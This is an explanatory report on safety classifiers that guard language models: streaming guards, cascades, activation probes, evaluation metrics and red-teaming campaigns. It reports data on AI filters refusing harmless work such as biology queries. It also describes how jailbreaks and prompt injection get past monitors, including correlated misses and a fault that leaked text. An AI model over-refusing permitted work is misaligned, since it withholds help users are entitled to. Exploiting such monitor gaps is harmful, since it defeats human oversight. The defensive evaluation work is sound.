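The five scores then become 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The harmless answer pays for its brief spike at every later token, and training pushes the spike down. The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token receives a correction, which can make training unstable. The team therefore blended the two methods:

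$$p_k = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_k) + \omega \max_{j \le k}\, \sigma(z_j)$$

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, so the classifier learns from every token at first and from its highest score later.

Brief spikes matter because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens in an answer, as it does with the number of parts in a picture. If each token had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, a 600-token answer would have about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by having their streaming guard count an answer as unsafe only after two consecutive tokens are flagged.

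A filter can detect a harmful answer and still act too late, because text that has already appeared on the screen can't be taken back. Sharma and colleagues checked for this with 10,000 jailbreak attempts. They cut each answer where the output filter would have stopped it and had a language model judge the part the user would have seen. That part was already harmful in 117 attempts (1.17%). The rate among answers that the output filter stopped must be higher, because the input filter had stopped many attempts before there was any answer to cut.

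Zhao and colleagues trained their streaming guard on a different target, the token at which the harm begins. To find it in an unsafe answer, they cut the answer off after each token in turn and had several language models finish it. An opening failed the first check if at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial. But models can write unsafe endings to a harmless opening, so another model judged the opening on its own. The last token of the first opening to fail both checks became the boundary, and the researchers gave that token and every later one the answer's label.

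This method needs much more computing to prepare the training data, but the guard doesn't have to predict harm that hasn't appeared yet. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 813 answers in which people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. It was slower on 569 samples that included a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, catching the harm within 128 tokens (nearly a hundred English words) in about 67% of cases. On standard tests, the streaming guard's average F1 was about two points below that of the version for finished answers, which has the advantage of reading the ending.

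A short delay can let a system take text back. Zhao and colleagues also tested their guard in a system that holds a buffer of 40 tokens. When the guard flags something, the system deletes the recent text and the model tries again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of answers that a language model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average, which most people would barely notice with a fast model.

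### Exchange classifiers and cascades

The 2025 system used separate filters for the prompt and the answer, and some attacks beat it by splitting the harm between the two. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with one exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone, then scores the prompt and the growing answer together, a batch of tokens at a time. They found that their existing input filter did this job well without special training.

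The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the two filters it replaced. The old output filter was a small model. The team built the new classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model, and used it to read answers as well as prompts.

Cunningham and colleagues recovered this cost, and much more, with a cascade. A cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier, which decides whether to block. If the first classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

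$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and escalated about 10% of exchanges to it. If c₂ is 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade, because switching to a newer, more efficient second-stage model had by itself cut compute by a factor of three.

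A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing but doesn't bother the user, because the second stage can still let the answer through. The first threshold can therefore be low, and it needs to be, because an exchange that the first stage doesn't escalate gets no further check. If the first stage escalates 95% of forbidden exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those, the system blocks only about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming.

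According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, OpenAI has also described a cascade, which guards against biological misuse of its GPT-5 reasoning models. The first stage is a fast classifier that identifies the topic, rather than signs of an attack as Anthropic's does. A reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the lightweight first-stage classifier used 77% of the total compute because it had to process everything. Any further large saving had to come from reducing the compute used by that stage.

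### Probes on the model's own activations

When a language model writes a token, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Normally the system uses them once and throws them away. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_k = W^{\top}\psi_k + b, \qquad p_k = \sigma(z_k)$$

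Here ψₖ is the list of activations at token k, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer, because probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

Probes need very little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

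Such a simple classifier can jump from one token to the next, so the team trained it on averaged logits. The average at token k covers that token and the ones just before it, M tokens in all:

$$\bar{z}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} z_{k-j}$$

With this smoothing, it usually takes a run of suspicious tokens to trigger a block, rather than one odd token. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

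The loss function also needed to change. Imagine two answers that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one becomes dangerous and the other doesn't. A loss that counts every token equally pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, even though it contains nothing forbidden. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to the tokens at which the probe's harm score was highest:

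$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=M}^{n} w_k\,\text{BCE}\big(u, \sigma(\bar{z}_k)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_k/\kappa}}{\sum_{j=M}^{n} e^{\bar{z}_j/\kappa}}$$

The weights wₖ add up to 1 and are calculated with a softmax. The constant κ, or temperature, controls how much of the weight goes to the highest scores. The team set it to 1. Suppose the smoothed logits at three points in an answer are −4, −2 and 3. The third point then gets about 99% of the weight. If the answer is forbidden, the probe is right to score that point highly, and the low scores during the harmless opening add almost nothing to the loss. If the answer is permitted, the high score is a false alarm that makes up nearly the whole loss, and training lowers that score. As with the cumulative maximum, the highest scores matter most, but here every token still receives some correction.

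Cunningham and colleagues compared these choices on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming. Smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best. The combination also did better than the cumulative maximum, with or without the gradual blending of the 2025 system. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe, close to the rate for a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let a probe block answers by itself.

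In the finished system of January 2026, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 1, a probability of 0.73, and the classifier gives −2, a probability of 0.12. The final logit is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, a probability of about 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer would continue. The second stage can clear an answer that the probe scored above the threshold, but a very high probe score can outweigh a classifier score slightly below it.

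The team ran this system for a month in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The table shows how much compute each of the four designs uses, with the system of separate filters set at 100.

| Design | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 |
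| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 |

The last design uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier and about one-eighth that of the first cascade. The 2025 system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model, while Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the last design adds roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

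Most of the 23.7% in extra compute probably went to reading prompts. Sharma and colleagues based their estimate on a sample of traffic in which the average input, including earlier conversation and documents, was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600. Inputs therefore made up 97% of what the two classifiers read. They also assumed that the output filter ran once on each finished answer, so the estimate excludes any extra compute needed to check answers as they stream.

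Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect misuse for cyberattacks. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that DeepMind's probe passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together, the probe and Flash do better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Moving from short inputs to long ones was the hardest part. A probe has to be trained for each model it guards and needs access to that model's activations. A company that builds its product on another firm's model usually can't get those activations, so it has to rely on a separate classifier.

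### Why a second filter may add little

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of forbidden answers, and the system blocks an answer if either filter flags it. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss an answer only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they fail on exactly the same answers, they will jointly miss 10%, and the second filter will have added nothing except cost and perhaps more false positives. For two filters with the same miss rate m, and a correlation ρ between their misses, the joint miss rate is

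$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 5.5%, so even a moderate correlation removes half the benefit of independence.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing three classifiers on recorded jailbreak attempts: the probe, the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and another separate classifier about a third of that size. They calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two classifiers order the same cases from least to most harmful. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the two separate classifiers did. A plausible reason is that the separate classifiers work from the text, while the probe works from the internal state of the model writing it.

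A rank correlation is only indirect evidence, because it covers all the cases, including attacks that both classifiers catch easily, while safety depends on the attacks that both miss. The better evidence is that averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two separate classifiers, although the second pair takes more compute to run. The team set every combination to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection, so the improvement didn't come from simply blocking more. However, they chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks they reported results on, which inflates the figures. The effect is probably small for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.

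It is less clear how long this advantage would last against attackers who know about the probe. The recorded attacks came from tests of other systems, so nobody had designed them to defeat the probe. Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, Google DeepMind has reported that its probe techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which people adjust in response to a defence. The two companies' probes cover different subjects, so both could be right. But a low correlation on old attacks is weak evidence about new ones, because attackers look for prompts on which both filters fail.

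Anthropic also trained its probe and separate classifiers on the same kind of data, which language models generated from one written constitution. If the constitution leaves out a dangerous topic, all of them are likely to miss it, even if they process the text differently.

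## Scoring a filter: missed harm, false alarms and the threshold

Every filter needs a threshold, and almost any threshold lets some forbidden outputs through and blocks some permitted ones. Testers summarise these errors with a few standard metrics. These can rank the same filters differently, so it matters which one a company reports.

### Recall, false-positive rate, precision and F1

To score a filter, a tester runs it on examples that already have labels. The tester counts the false negatives (FN) and false positives (FP), along with the true positives (TP), which are forbidden outputs that the filter blocks, and the true negatives (TN), which are permitted outputs that it lets through. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

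$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Recall is the share of forbidden outputs that the filter blocks. If the examples come from a distribution of prompts D, recall is the same as prompt-level coverage on D. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted outputs that the filter blocks, and precision is the share of its blocks that are correct. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. It does not count true negatives.

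Suppose a test set contains 100 forbidden outputs and 10,000 permitted ones. These invented results show one filter at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Forbidden outputs blocked | Permitted outputs blocked | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 200 | 98% | 2% | 33% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 50 | 95% | 0.5% | 66% | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 85 | 10 | 85% | 0.1% | 89% | 0.87 |
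| 0.9 | 60 | 1 | 60% | 0.01% | 98% | 0.75 |

A filter with a lower threshold blocks everything it would block with a higher one, and usually more, so recall and the false-positive rate rise together. A developer who wants to improve one without worsening the other needs a better filter.

The best threshold by F1 here is 0.7. Suppose the test set had 1,000 forbidden outputs instead of 100, and the filter blocked the same share of them at each threshold. F1 would then be 0.95 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.7, so 0.5 would look best, even though only the mix of test examples had changed.

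### F1 on lopsided test sets

This dependence on the mix means that a useless filter can score well when nearly every example is harmful. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that screen prompts for jailbreaks. One of their test sets had 3,296 prompts, 97% of them malicious. A filter that blocked every prompt in this set would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.97, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.97 / 1.97, or 0.985. Their own three-stage system scored 0.573.

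Their system is clearly more useful than one that blocks everything. But the set has only about 100 harmless prompts, so precision is bound to be high for any filter that catches a fair number of attacks, and F1 depends almost entirely on recall. If precision was close to 1, an F1 of 0.573 means a recall of about 40%. A hundred harmless prompts are also far too few to measure a low false-positive rate.

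One partial remedy is macro-averaged F1, which Zaratiana and colleagues used to compare guard models. It is normally the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. The always-block filter would score 0.985 on the harmful class and zero on the harmless class, for an average of about 0.49. The low average reveals the filter's failure on harmless examples, but macro-averaged F1 still depends on the mix of examples.

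F1 scores from different reports are hard to compare for other reasons too. Llama Guard 4 averaged 82.5 on prompts in Zaratiana and colleagues' comparison and 75.8 on English prompts in Manohararajah and Thangarasa's, which used different benchmarks and calculated F1 only for the unsafe class. For guards that use the label "controversial", Manohararajah and Thangarasa calculated F1 twice on each benchmark, counting the label first as unsafe and then as safe, and kept the higher score. Llama Guard 4 could not benefit from this because it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

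### Comparing filters at the same refusal rate

To compare filters more fairly, a tester first sets each one's threshold so that they all block the same small share of ordinary traffic, then measures how much harm each catches. Without this step, two companies with identical filters could report different rows of the invented table, and the one reporting the 0.5 row would appear to catch much more than the one reporting the 0.7 row.

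Cunningham and colleagues calibrated most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. With 100,000 conversations, for example, the tester records the highest score in each and puts the threshold just below the 100th highest of these scores. Filters calibrated this way can be compared even though a score of 0.5 from one may mean something quite different from a score of 0.5 from another.

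The method needs a lot of harmless text. In a test set of 1,000 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is one conversation, and one more odd example can double it. Even a filter with no false alarms in 1,000 conversations could have a true rate of about 0.3%.

Filters with the same rate on WildChat can still refuse different shares of a company's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated a pair of separate input and output filters and a single exchange classifier to a 0.1% rate on WildChat. In production, the pair refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier 0.038%. A developer who cares about a particular group of users should also check the rate for that group.

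### When harm is rare

Whether a false-positive rate of 0.05% is negligible depends on how much harmless traffic there is for every harmful exchange. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 95%. The filter catches 95 of the harmful exchanges, but it also wrongly blocks 0.05% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 5,000. Its precision is 95 / 5,095, or just under 2%, which means about 53 wrongful blocks for each correct one.

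At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the filter would still catch 95 harmful exchanges but wrongly block about 38,000 harmless ones. Precision would fall to 0.25%, or one correct block in about 400.

In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the example, π is 0.00001. For half the blocks to be correct, f would have to be about 0.00095%, or one block in 105,000 harmless exchanges. No result in the published tests discussed here is close to that rate.

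A filter with such low precision can still be useful. Stopping 95 attempts to get help with a weapon may well be worth interrupting 5,000 other conversations, since most of those users can rephrase their requests or take them elsewhere. But a single block is not good evidence against a user. In this example, a company that closed every account after one block would mostly be shutting out innocent people. Repeated blocks are better evidence, although a toxicologist may also trigger many of them.

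The formula also helps interpret the refusal rates that companies report. A company can count how many queries its filter refused in production, but it rarely knows which refusals were correct. If harmful traffic is as rare as in the example, correct blocks make up at most 0.001% of traffic, so the total refusal rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate. This would not hold for a service under heavy attack.

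An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between subjects. If all the false alarms occurred in the 1% of traffic about chemistry or biology, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% for those subjects. A scientist who sent 20 such queries a day would get about one false alarm a day, and most other users would never get any.

### Deciding what counts as harmful

All these measures assume that the labels are right. People can label clear cases. Borderline cases are harder, and testers often use more than one judge for them. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that sound alarming with unsafe ones. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, the original evaluation used labels from two people and from GPT-4, on a four-level scale.

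Even a low rate of labelling errors limits what a test can measure. If people mislabel 3% of the harmful outputs and 3% of the harmless ones in a set with 500 of each, a perfect filter would disagree with 30 of the labels. Its measured recall, precision and F1 would all be 97%, and its measured false-positive rate would be 3%. A difference of one F1 point between two filters could come from labelling errors alone, and nobody could use the set to check whether a filter's false-positive rate was 0.05%.

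Labelling by hand is also slow, so most large tests use a language model or a smaller classifier as the judge. The choice of judge becomes part of the test. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, originally came with 16 attack methods and its own classifier for judging answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* describes a version from a Stanford leaderboard that sends each request directly, without an attack, and uses a different classifier. Results from both versions are called "HarmBench" scores, but they measure different things.

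A judge that gives only a yes or a no has trouble when a jailbroken model agrees to help but writes something too general or too wrong to be useful. Rubric grading deals with this by checking the answer against a list of specific points. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 500 adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety, each with its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions. A panel of language models does the grading, according to Scale AI, the company that developed the test. *FORTRESS* also pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one to measure excessive refusals.

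Cunningham and colleagues, following the method of Sharma and colleagues' 2025 paper, compared each answer with what the model would write without safeguards:

1. A model without safeguards answers the target question.
2. A language model turns the important details of such answers into a rubric.
3. Several calls to a language model grade the red-teamer's answer against the rubric.
4. The answer counts as harmful if it earns at least half the points that the unguarded model earned.

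If the unguarded model earns 16 points, for example, the red-teamer needs eight. This is a sensible way to measure how much information the safeguards held back. Jailbreaks often make answers worse, by very different amounts. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

The half-score rule is a poorer measure of danger because its threshold depends on the unguarded model's score. An answer that scores nine points counts as harmful if the unguarded model scores 16 but not if a more capable one scores 20, although a reader could do exactly the same things with the answer in either case. The points may also differ in importance, so an answer could earn half of them without including the one step that matters, or include that step and still score less than half. If the unguarded model's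 answers leave something out, the rubric will probably leave it out too.

Testers also have to decide which text to grade when a filter cuts an answer short. In their tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues graded the model's complete answer but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed, since the user could have received something harmful before the flag. Grading only the text the user would have seen avoids this problem.

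### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that yield a forbidden output which reaches the user. It describes the model and its safeguards together. If the model gives a forbidden answer to a share h of attacks, and the filter blocks a share c of those answers, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = h\,(1-c)$$

If a model answers 20% of attacks and its filter blocks 95% of those answers, 1% of attacks succeed. The rate is also 1% if the model answers only 2% of attacks and the filter misses half of the answers. The low rate is good for the public in both cases, but the second filter is poor, and a jailbreak that weakened the model's refusals would expose that. To score the filter alone, a tester has to know what the model produced before the filter acted.

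Mistakes by the judge distort low rates the most. Let a be the true attack success rate, r the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,r + (1-a)\,f$$

If the true rate a is 1%, a judge with r = 90% and f = 2% would give a measured rate m of about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the "successes" it counted would be mistakes. A stricter judge, with r = 70% and f = 0.1%, would give 0.8% for the same answers. A tester can estimate r and f by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions, then correct the measured rate with a = (m − f) / (r − f). Estimates from one kind of answer may not hold for another, though, since changes of style can cause a judge to make errors.

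The number of attempts matters at least as much. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports the chance that an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons breaks a system's safeguards in one attempt. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 51% chance of breaking Astra's safeguards at least once and about a 95% chance of breaking Gemini's.

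Those assumptions are one extreme. At the other, 1.4% of the attack prompts might always work against Astra and the rest never. Repeating a randomly chosen prompt 50 times would then leave the chance of success at 1.4%. The single-attempt rate is the same in both cases, so only repeated sampling can show which is closer to the truth. A real attacker would also change the prompt after each failure.

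Other tests allow several attempts from the start. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite OpenAI's results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Across fifteen attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If 8.5% is the chance of at least one success in fifteen independent attempts, the chance per attempt is only about 0.6%. Comparing another system's single-attempt rate with 8.5% instead of 0.6% could reverse the conclusion about which system was safer. The attacks differ too, so even the converted figure isn't comparable with Gray Swan's.

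### How often filters block harmless work

Manohararajah and Thangarasa's comparison from November 2026 includes false alarms as well as F1. They used PHTest and the thousand hardest prompts from OR-Bench, both sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Every flag in the table came from a guard model acting as a filter, so it doesn't include chatbot refusals.

| Guard model | F1, English prompts | PHTest prompts flagged | Hardest OR-Bench prompts flagged |
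|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard (4 billion parameters) | 88.9 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Polyglot-DC1-Guard (1.7 billion) | 88.0 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion) | 89.9 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 88.1 | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (21 billion) | 86.3 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 75.8 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The two Polyglot guards are the testers' own products. On PHTest, the larger one wrongly flagged 9.8% of the prompts, while the rates for gpt-oss-safeguard and both versions of Qwen3Guard were 17.8% to 29.2%. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged only 6.8%, but its F1 was much lower. It may have acted as if it had a high threshold. Since nobody matched the guards' refusal rates before comparing them, the table can't show how Llama Guard 4 would do at a lower threshold.

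Some guards look worse on the second set. Qwen3Guard's larger version has the best F1 in the table, only one point above Polyglot's, yet it flagged more than four fifths of the hardest OR-Bench prompts. This would have been hard to predict from an F1 average over the other benchmarks. The percentages are also a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate that ordinary users would see, because people chose the prompts in both sets for being easy to misjudge. Both sets contain only prompts, so they don't measure false alarms on a model's answers.

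Production figures are far lower. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that their classifiers increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. In Cunningham and colleagues' month-long trial from December 2025 to January 2026, the newer system would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both figures count only blocks by the classifiers, not refusals by the model itself.

This sevenfold fall is progress for users, but most of it probably didn't come from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older arrangement of separate input and output filters, and that version refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two of their intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final one. The systems guarded different models at different times, so small gaps between these rates may reflect the traffic as much as the filters.

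Biologists have faced refusals much more often than the average user. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* sent the same prompts about biological research to 19 models, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model's provider predicted how often it refused, but the model's country of origin did not. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere, with a wide margin of error (roughly 6 to 78) after accounting for the small number of models.

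*RefusalBench* attributes this difference to how users reach the model, not to the model's parameters. Of the refusals from Anthropic's service, 99.8% carried the same code for a safety-policy block, which suggests a filter. Anthropic's later decision to retrain Claude Fable 5's overcautious biology classifier is consistent with this. The code alone does not show whether the prompt or the answer triggered the block.

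A system can refuse clearly dangerous prompts without refusing most harmless ones about biology. On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, nine models refused at least 95% of a group of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. These percentages combine any blocks by filters with refusals by the models, so the 91% can't be attributed to a filter without more information. The test for dangerous prompts used only 15 prompts, and it would not detect a system that failed under a jailbreak.

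The leaderboard ranks how well systems tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones, using Youden's J, which is recall on the dangerous prompts minus the false-positive rate on the harmless ones. Unlike F1, J doesn't change with the proportion of dangerous prompts in the test set. A system that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing. J works well when false-positive rates range from 3% to 91%, but it is too coarse for production filters. With recall at 95%, J is 0.9495 for a false-positive rate of 0.05% and 0.9462 for a rate of 0.38%, although the second filter blocks more than seven times as many harmless prompts.

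### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index that scores systems on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five component tests. Four are adapted from public evaluations, including FORTRESS and OR-Bench, and the company developed the fifth to check whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index covers requests that almost everyone condemns, in areas such as child safety, self-harm, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out subjects such as bias and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context.

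The score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Suppose it were an arithmetic mean with weights of two thirds and one third. A system that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 83, the same as one that refused 80% and answered 90%. A bank and a university would probably want different systems, so anyone choosing one should look at the two rates separately.

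Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by a provider's API, the interface through which software sends requests, from refusals by the model. Developers can often tell the two apart by the response, because a filter's block can arrive as an error or a refusal marker, while a model that declines by itself writes an ordinary message. Knowing the source helps them find a remedy, since changing a filter's threshold won't affect a refusal that the model learned in training. API refusals still can't be used as a score for output filters, because input filters can cause them too.

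For its index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. Leaving out the classifiers reflects what a determined attacker could do with a downloaded model. As a result, a proprietary system may outscore an open-weight one even if the two models are equally good at refusing. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter would have to test that combination itself.

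## Red-teaming campaigns against deployed filters

Participants in a red-teaming campaign keep changing their prompts until they get past the filter or give up, which is closer to what a real attacker does than running a benchmark's fixed set of prompts. The results are harder to interpret, though, because they depend on who took part, what the organiser paid for and what counted as getting past the filter.

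### Setting up a campaign

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends five steps for a developer that wants to know whether its safeguards prevent misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including any that keep dangerous users out altogether and any that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, partly through outsiders.
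4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and let others criticise the reasoning.

A red-teaming campaign is one source of evidence about whether safeguards meet a stated requirement, and its design should depend on that requirement. If the safeguards must stop a novice from getting help with a chemical weapon, the organiser needs questions that a novice would have to ask, and red-teamers at least as skilled as a novice. The same campaign would provide little evidence about whether the safeguards could stop a well-funded laboratory.

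*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer might set up a red-teaming campaign. The assumed attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The red team may do anything that person could do, such as rewording a question, using other AI models or buying jailbreaks on black markets. Red-teamers know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will. They may answer the questions in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas a real attacker would need answers in the order the work requires.

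Searching for jailbreaks is tedious, and some testers would rather not find any. An employee who owns shares in the company, for example, may lose money if a jailbreak delays a launch. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors who have no such stake, paying them a wage plus a bonus for successful jailbreaks, and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. They also propose a public bounty that pays only for successful jailbreaks.

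Organisers usually judge success by a rubric score, but they also have to decide how many answers a red-teamer may submit. A penalty for each wrong submission simulates the time a novice would lose by acting on bad instructions. Allowing unlimited submissions is more generous to the attacker, and showing red-teamers the correct answers in advance is more generous still. Passing under generous rules is stronger evidence that a system is safe for the public, but such rules can also make a sound system look weak.

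A campaign also needs a stopping rule. Stopping at the first success tends to overstate how often attacks succeed, while stopping when the red-teamers lose interest may make the filter look more secure than it is. Most of the campaigns below ended on a fixed date or after a fixed set of attacks. Clymer and colleagues recommend that the developer keep testing for as long as the product is available, because the public will keep looking for jailbreaks too.

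### Anthropic's 2025 bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of their classifiers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for finding security flaws. They received 800 applications, which a language model graded for effort, skill and ethics. They invited 405 people, most of whom had some experience of jailbreaking. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three.

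The red-teamers received a description of the system's design and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. An answer counted if it earned at least half the rubric score of a typical answer from an unguarded model. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

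No participant found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions. Participants submitted 113 reports, of which Sharma and colleagues excluded 28, mostly because they did not apply or attacked the wrong subject. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-score standard. At a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful participant got answers to six across all their reports. Only one report appeared to contain answers to all ten, and it exploited the software fault that let text through after the classifier had flagged it.

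Anthropic described this as more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, which is the low end of its estimate. Its central figure was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The team derived the estimate from usage logs and calibrated it with participants' own reports of their hours, which may be overstated. At 4,720 hours, the average active participant spent about 26 hours on the task, and the $95,000 the programme paid out comes to roughly $20 an hour. That is low for skilled security work, and better-paid attackers might have tried harder.

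The biggest weakness of the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. The bounty showed that a very strict filter could withstand a few hundred motivated people for thousands of hours, but a usable filter has to let much more traffic through.

The finding of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest. One very resistant question is enough to prevent anyone from answering all ten, even if the filter protects the other nine poorly. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on similar grounds on his blog, where he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

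Sharma and colleagues respond that a novice needs help with every step. Their simple model gives an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful red-teamer. If the steps were independent and partial answers were useless, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is a fair argument for prioritizing universal jailbreaks. But a real attacker can retry a failed step, look it up elsewhere or ask another company's model, so the true protection is probably much smaller than this calculation implies, and Willison is right that partial jailbreaks deserve attention.

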